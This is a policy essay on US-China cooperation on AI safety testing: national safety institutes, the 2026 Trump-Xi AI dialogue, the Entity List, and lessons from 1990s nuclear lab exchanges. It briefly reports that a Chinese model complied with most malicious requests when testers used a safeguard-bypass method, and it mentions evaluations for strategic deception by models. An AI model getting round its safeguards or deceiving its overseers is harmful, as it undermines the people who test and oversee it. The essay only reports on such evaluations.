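Singapore is the clearest example of a network member that also works with Chinese institutes. It has done red-teaming work with BAAI, and in April 2025, a month after the listing, it hosted a conference on safety research priorities. Researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and American companies took part. Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, which suggests that such a partnership does not by itself rule out contact with Chinese institutes. It does not show that Washington would accept the exchange of sensitive tests.

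Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. China has had a representative on the report's advisory panel. This is a form of official contact, but it involves reviewing published research, without access to anyone's models.

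Canada and the EU belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members can do a good deal of work without a Chinese partner. In June 2025, the network published a joint exercise testing how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Mandarin. Canada's rule on research grants discourages its scientists from working with certain foreign institutions, whatever its safety institute decides.

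The American institute, CAISI, deals with Chinese AI mainly by testing it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. That September, CAISI reported that when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI could run these tests without help from a Chinese institute because DeepSeek publishes its models.

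Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that American officials had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. The paper calls CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion of testing but awkward as a diplomatic counterpart, because its work ties it to sometimes politicized American assessments of Chinese companies. A Chinese tester might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would use a frank answer in its next public report on DeepSeek. That risk is lower for now, since administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations.

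### The Shanghai conferences

China has meanwhile been building its own institutions. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it released an action plan for global AI governance and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but Graylin and colleagues note that no major Western democracy joined. Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote speech for the first time, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

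Governments can stay out of the organization and still meet with China. Some foreign embassies sent science officials to CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue during the conference, and ten days earlier Western governments had been able to meet China in Geneva at the first UN dialogue on AI governance open to all member states. Graylin thinks Western governments should consider observer status in the new organization, or at least technical work on its testing standards. In his view, a boycott would leave the training of officials and engineers in poorer countries to Beijing. But he thinks China founded the organization partly to set standards before the UN can, and a Western observer would have little power to prevent that.

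Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Western governments can work on such a standard without recognizing CnAISDA, which may help officials who want technical contact without choosing a Chinese partner.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The two governments had tried an official AI dialogue once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Scott Singer says the Americans brought technical experts, whereas Asia Society describes such expertise as sorely lacking. That November, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did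 not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Washington did not publish a matching statement at first, and the main American account was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television remark about a protocol on non-state actors.

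Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and said follow-up work would also go through it (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

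Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the next exchange would take place by November and that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" instead.

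Trump put limits on the agreement almost immediately. He told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Exchanging private tests or model access seems hard to reconcile with that remark, but discussing general testing methods might be compatible with it, since Bessent proposed something similar about six weeks later.

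In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. His remarks come closer to describing the work of CAISI and the Chinese institutes than any other statement either government has made about the dialogue, but he did not announce a signed agreement.

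Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement.

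In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither side's reported remarks mention exchanging testing practices. Trump's position was also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

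The summit may not have been the November exchange that the two governments had promised. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month and proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting on the 27th took place.

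Relations had worsened by the end of the month. The US announced plans for new 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and on 30 November China restricted exports of some advanced robots. Hours later, three US departments and offices warned American companies about the growing risks of doing business in China (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). Trump and Xi are still due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

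Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it gets attention from two senior officials who meet often. But any dispute over tariffs, chips or rare earths could disrupt it, even if the negotiators leave those subjects off the AI agenda. A technical working group might survive a tariff dispute more easily, but neither government has announced one.

### Which Chinese body would exchange testing practices

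No published account of the dialogue names the Chinese body that would carry out the exchange Bessent described. The commerce ministry speaks for the process, but there is no sign that it tests models. The table lists the more plausible candidates and the main difficulty with each.

| Chinese body | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national cyber emergency center | Wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's closest thing to an official list of advanced AI risks | Work under the regulator responsible for censorship |
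| CAICT | Tests AI products and belongs to a ministry | Its own tests mix extreme risks with control of content |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Perhaps the strongest evaluator in China | No known power to demand other developers' models |
| Beijing-AISI | Research on extreme risks, and a director well known abroad | Not a member of CnAISDA |
| BAAI | A model-testing platform and contacts with foreign scientists | On the Entity List |
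| CnAISDA | Access to several of these bodies at once | Does no testing itself and includes BAAI |

CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory look like the best fit for the exchange Bessent described. CAICT is part of the government and could report through its ministry, while the laboratory's engineers would understand CAISI's technical questions. Beijing could also send people from both, led by a commerce ministry official. Asia Society's analysts hope the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give those members more power.

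None of these bodies matches CAISI exactly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, and its testers work closely with American companies. Asia Society thinks CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese developers but doesn't see testers as closely integrated into their work. China's technical institutes also don't seem to have channels to the police and other security bodies that would let them test a model under classified conditions. If CAISI explained how it examines an unreleased model, some of the Chinese participants might therefore have no comparable access to describe.

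The American side is unsettled too. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. CAISI is also not a regulator. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its national laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. That experience would help in talks on weapons risks, but most of it would be hard to share. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little background in testing AI.

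### Whether a listed institute could take part

US export law would let BAAI's scientists join a Chinese delegation and discuss published methods, but an American official would need a license to give them an unpublished test. The US government runs the dialogue and issues the licenses, so it could in principle make an exception, but it would have to treat BAAI as a safe recipient after accusing it of building models and chips for defense.

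Asia Society calls BAAI's possible participation "awkward". BIS listed BAAI in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, not under Biden as Asia Society says. Officials who wanted to work with BAAI would therefore have to explain why their own administration had changed its view, which is probably harder than reversing a predecessor's decision.

Beijing can avoid the problem by sending people from other institutes, and an American delegation can ask for them. Excluding BAAI is harder if China insists on CnAISDA as the counterpart. Naming individual participants would let the network contribute without a formal decision about BAAI's place in it, though Beijing might still want that decision. Graylin and colleagues report that removing Chinese companies from American lists was the most common request they heard in Shanghai, although the companies pressing hardest were Alibaba and Tencent.

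### Bypassing the institutes, or needing them later

This record may mean that governments are bypassing the institutes. Ministers and trade negotiators arranged each step of the 2026 dialogue, which has so far produced an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither required an institute to test anything. An incident channel needs an official who can answer quickly for the government, which no institute can do.

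The institutes' absence from these meetings is weaker evidence than it may seem that governments are bypassing them, though. Governments normally agree to hold a dialogue before they send specialists to it, and scientists can help prepare a minister without attending. A technical session on testing from which both countries excluded their testers would be much stronger evidence, but there is no public account of one.

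The other interpretation is that the institutes will become necessary once the talks turn technical. This is likely if the two governments want to compare how they test models. Suppose an American official says a model failed to produce working instructions for a cyberattack. The Chinese side would need to know how the testers had run the test. A trade negotiator could read out prepared answers but would struggle with follow-up questions.

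But the two sides might only give short presentations, which officials could base on published documents. After Trump's comments about not opening up to China, the American side may not be allowed to offer more. In that case, the institutes might help write the Chinese presentation without gaining a working relationship with CAISI.

Companies could also fill part of the gap. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the incident plan lacked private-sector involvement. But on 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge China rejected. Bessent might find it easier to justify meeting Shanghai AI Laboratory, even though it is state-backed, than a company his own government accuses of stealing from American developers.

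The evidence so far fits a narrow version of the bypass interpretation, in which governments make the agreements themselves and haven't yet decided how much technical help they want. The makeup of the next delegations will be a better guide than another summit statement. Asia Society's analysts plan to watch for Zeng Yi, a scientist many foreigners already know, on the Chinese team. But Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation, which has won PLA contracts, so the Americans would still face the question of military ties even if the Chinese delegation excluded BAAI.

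## Whether engagement has lowered risk or lent legitimacy

If contact with the institutes lowers risk, Chinese practice should change afterwards in ways that the contact can explain. Chinese testers might start checking for a danger they had ignored, or a company might hold back a model after a foreign warning. If contact lends legitimacy, the institutes should gain standing or access from having foreign partners, for example by citing joint meetings when they ask to be removed from a US list. Both can happen at once, but neither is easy to prove, because Chinese scientists and officials had their own reasons for much of what they did after the contact.

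### Foreign contact and the origins of CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had both Chinese and foreign origins. Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s. By 2023, Chinese researchers were publishing detailed surveys of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. That October, prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford calling for coordinated global action on safety research. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley soon afterwards, and several well-connected Chinese experts began to want a Chinese counterpart.

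China would probably have had safety researchers without any of these meetings. The idea of a national network was also circulating by June 2024, when Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and Max Tegmark's remarks at BAAI's conference drew enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. But Chinese experts could hardly have built a counterpart to foreign institutes if those institutes hadn't existed. Contact explains CnAISDA's form and timing better than it explains Chinese concern about AI risk. The network does no testing itself, so its most certain effect so far has been to make further contact easier.

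Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Paris the next February. China's domestic commitments borrowed from the Seoul text, and the version that companies renewed under CnAISDA's name in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on preventing extreme risks. But according to AI Frontiers, the Chinese signatories had still not fulfilled the Seoul commitments, so the shared wording is better evidence that companies adopted the language than that they changed their behavior.

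### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 test results are better evidence, because they show what Chinese testers did. AI Frontiers reported that Chinese evaluators had previously paid limited attention to strategic deception by models and to the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in the risks it covered and the methods it used. The laboratory also used the British institute's Inspect software.

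Much of this could have happened without any meetings. The laboratory already had weapons questions in SALAD-Bench, and an engineer in Shanghai could have downloaded Inspect and learned the methods from published Western reports without speaking to a British tester. The case therefore supports publishing safety tools more strongly than it supports holding dialogues.

Personal contact may still have helped. Concordia AI published the results jointly with the laboratory, and Concordia staff member Kwan Yee Ng had been on the writing team of the International AI Safety Report. People who work on such a report know which tests foreign specialists take seriously and whom to ask about them. How much this affected the laboratory's choices is unknown.

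Better testing also lowers risk only if someone acts on the results. For example, risk would clearly fall if the laboratory found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen and the developer then retrained the model before release. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against global-scale dangers.

### What the unofficial dialogues produced

Tsinghua and Brookings had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Tsinghua researchers. The talks produced three reports on AI terminology, as well as reports on the two sides' research. Xiao Qian, who has taken part in such dialogues, says they help reduce misunderstanding and that many experts on both sides share similar concerns.

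Agreed definitions are useful when a word such as *anquan* can mean either safety or security, but they seem to spread slowly. In October 2025, six years after the Tsinghua-Brookings talks began, a different group of American and Chinese experts still noted that the Chinese term doesn't match what Americans mean by "AI security".

That group was meeting in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. Its recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The participants, who included former officials, academics and people from industry, agreed that uniform test standards were too ambitious for now. They proposed "interoperable" methods instead, meaning each country could keep its own tests as long as the other could interpret the results. They also wanted the two governments to open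 talks on AI safety and agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers.

Some of what the experts recommended later happened. The two governments restarted an official AI dialogue in 2026, and Scott Bessent expected it to cover testing. The recommendations may have helped, but Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the Beijing meeting, and the experts already expected high-level contact to continue through 2026. Former officials often know what their governments are considering, so they may have anticipated the policy without causing it.

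One of the group's proposals is a better test because it was more specific. The group wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from disputes between the two countries. The governments instead made their AI dialogue part of the trade negotiations, so the experts' advice had little visible effect on this point.

The evidence on military AI is more ambiguous. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, starting with unofficial dialogues. Five months later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI. The proposal may have influenced that agreement, but extending the nuclear understanding was an obvious next step, and officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

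Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons have a longer record than those on AI. Brad Roberts reviewed several of them in 2020 for a center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Roberts concluded that the talks had helped each side understand the other's doctrines, terms and fears, but had neither produced lasting policy change nor reduced mistrust much. The AI dialogues seem to have had similar results so far.

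### BAAI's appeal to its dialogues

BAAI has used its safety contacts as critics of engagement would predict. According to Cheng, BAAI said in its statement against the Entity List decision that it had actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety. The foreign scientists who joined those dialogues had unintentionally given BAAI part of its defense.

This shows that BAAI sought legitimacy, but not that it gained any. An institute that had never worked for the military would probably have made the same appeal. The appeal did not persuade Washington, since BAAI was still on the list in late 2026. It would be much stronger evidence if officials had removed an institute from the list, or approved a grant or an export license for it, partly because of its safety contacts.

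Safety dialogues can also give Chinese participants a chance to ask for access. The consensus paper that recommended talks on loss of control also called for a process to remove companies from control lists and asked the United States to consider easier conference visas for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose industry would benefit. But the American delegates also endorsed these requests, and a removal process would not guarantee that any company was removed.

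CnAISDA's members have gained most clearly at home. Singer and colleagues thought that the successful launch in Paris had raised the members' political standing, and AI Frontiers later reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. Advocates of contact want the members to gain this legitimacy, because a ministry may find it harder to ignore an expert with a foreign following. But the prestige also benefits Tsinghua as a whole, including any engineers there who work on PLA contracts.

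### The nuclear laboratories' exchanges

In the closest precedent, the American laboratories that design US nuclear weapons worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) in the 1990s on keeping nuclear material secure. CAEP designs China's nuclear weapons, and nobody disputed its military role.

The contacts grew out of scientific visits that began in the late 1970s. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes a visit in June 1990 to the Lop Nur test site and several CAEP sites. The hosts gave the five American visitors extraordinary access even though they knew that only two were full-fledged weapons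 scientists. The other three had links to foreign intelligence analysis.

In July 1994, State Department official Robert Einhorn asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges in support of American arms control policy. The Soviet collapse had shown how quickly political turmoil could leave nuclear material unprotected, and that spring Hecker had found security lax or missing at a civilian institute near Beijing. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, which gave CAEP's scientists new work in arms control. Nancy Hayden of Sandia National Laboratories, who took part in the first exchanges, recalled that the scientists "suddenly found themselves thrust into roles they had no idea how to fulfill", according to 1619 Education.

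Nancy Prindle, who managed the China programs at Sandia, describes the program's strict rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Each side contributed its own work and equipment, and no American money went to China. Officials did not join the exchanges, but representatives of six US agencies and offices reviewed them. On the Chinese side, a committee of CAEP scientists approved each activity, and until early 1998 the military's science and technology commission gave final approval.

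In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help to control nuclear exports. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Sichuan to attend. One CAEP representative said afterwards that the academy should have a similar role in China. The State Council issued new rules on nuclear exports that same week, so the workshop can't have caused them, though it may have helped CAEP's scientists to apply them. The US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

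The Chinese also turned down an American proposal for a joint study of ground tremors from mining, which would help monitors tell mine explosions from nuclear tests. China's testing institute refused because the data might let outsiders work out the size of its past tests. CAEP said the subject was outside its responsibilities.

The main project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research institute near Beijing. It showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine locks, sensors and accounting into one system for protecting nuclear material. Under the plan Prindle described, the Chinese would provide a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans would provide alarms, sensors and software to track the material.

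The Commerce Department put CAEP on the Entity List in June 1997, a year before the demonstration. The program continued despite the listing because the US government wanted the exchanges and supervised them closely.

Even close contact left much undisclosed. In October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues spent several days with CAEP's leaders, who spoke candidly about their work and said they wanted to conduct a few more nuclear tests. Hecker learned only later that CAEP had conducted a test that same week.

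### The Cox Committee and the end of the exchanges

In 1995, a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. In 1998, a US House committee under Christopher Cox began investigating American satellite companies, and that October it widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Its classified report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US nuclear weapons.

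After a March 1999 New York Times story about a breach at Los Alamos, Congress and federal agencies strongly discouraged further contact, and Beijing ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. According to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), the Cox Committee had alleged that China was using the exchanges to steal secrets.

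Later reviews confirmed part of the committee's account. In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it had not yet seen any effect on China's deployed forces. It also said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation, and recommended a separate assessment of them. Scholars at Stanford University criticized the committee more harshly, saying it had got some important facts wrong and reached unwarranted conclusions.

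Hecker emphasizes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for much of the period and promoted the exchanges, so he has a reason to defend both. The dates partly support him. The program's workshops could not have been the source of the W-88 leak because they began in 1996, after the informant came forward in 1995, but earlier visits are harder to rule out.

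At least one actual leak also occurred during another exchange. Peter Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, confessed in 1997 that he had passed China information about American laser fusion research, which scientists used to simulate nuclear explosions. He did so while lecturing there on an exchange program, according to the Wisconsin Project (2017), an American research group that tracks weapons proliferation. A careful list of topics might not have stopped him, because he already knew the sensitive information.

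### Whether the exchanges lowered nuclear risk

After the civilian work resumed, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved protection at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics and removed thousands of radioactive sources from other sites. A nuclear security training center that grew out of an agreement with the Obama administration opened in Beijing in 2016. China would have tightened security for the Olympics anyway, but Hecker says that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem and that it took several visits to change their minds. His account is direct evidence of influence, though he did the persuading himself.

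The effect on China's weapons sites is much less certain. Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. But in the same account, he says the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, since they lost direct contact with it after the Cox report.

CAEP also benefited. Hecker thinks its scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and organized research. CAEP later rebuilt itself as a modern, science-based laboratory and apparently followed the American model for maintaining warheads without testing them. It could have learned much of this from published work and from Chinese scientists returning from the United States. But Hecker's account supports Jeffrey Stoff's concern that practical expertise matters more than documents,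 though Hecker draws the opposite conclusion about whether to cooperate.

The break also did not isolate CAEP. Russian weapons scientists had been working with it since at least 1993, and a letter from its president shows that the relationship was still active in 2020. The Russian work dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, while the American exchanges had concentrated on securing material. When the United States and China ended their exchanges, they gave up the contact more likely to improve safety.

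The attempt to restart the program is a clearer case of an institute seeking legitimacy than BAAI's appeal. In early 2004, Hu Side, a former CAEP director, told Hecker that he supported renewed cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, first wanted a letter from a senior American official saying that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hu, many people in China had believed the Cox report's claim that the country's weapons scientists owed their success to theft, and this had hurt both him and Qian personally. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the program never resumed. Qian wanted the letter to restore reputations at home, and it would have given China no new technology.

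### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between nuclear security work and AI safety work is that some AI safety work can itself help someone do harm. An alarm on a vault helps keep plutonium inside and is of almost no use to a weapons designer. Some AI safety work is equally protective, but a detailed test of a model's dangerous abilities could be misused. The nuclear record therefore supports cooperation on incident reports or the security of model weights more strongly than it supports exchanging tests of models' biological abilities.

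Nuclear inspectors can also count material, so their accounts should show whether a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a vault. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and specialists have no comparable measure of whether a safety program has made models less dangerous. China had accepted international duties on nuclear material before the exchanges began, so the Americans could help Chinese scientists carry out an existing commitment, whereas no similar treaty covers AI.

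In the 1990s, state laboratories on both sides had the expertise and worked directly with the government bodies that controlled nuclear material. Private companies, however, own most of the leading AI models. Chinese nuclear officials who liked the 1998 demonstration could order their facilities to adopt its methods, but Shanghai AI Laboratory has no known power to make DeepSeek change a model.

The gap between the two countries was also much wider then. The United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests and China about 45, so the Chinese had far more to learn from working together. In AI, each side now has knowledge the other wants. American visitors could gain more from technical exchanges than their predecessors did, but Chinese hosts also have more reason to hold back.

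The risk of lending legitimacy is greater with BAAI than it was with CAEP, even though CAEP was the more dangerous partner. It was well known that CAEP designed nuclear weapons, so a joint workshop could not make it look like a civilian institute, and American officials planned their precautions accordingly. BAAI's military role is disputed, so a foreign invitation may affect what other scientists and governments believe about it.
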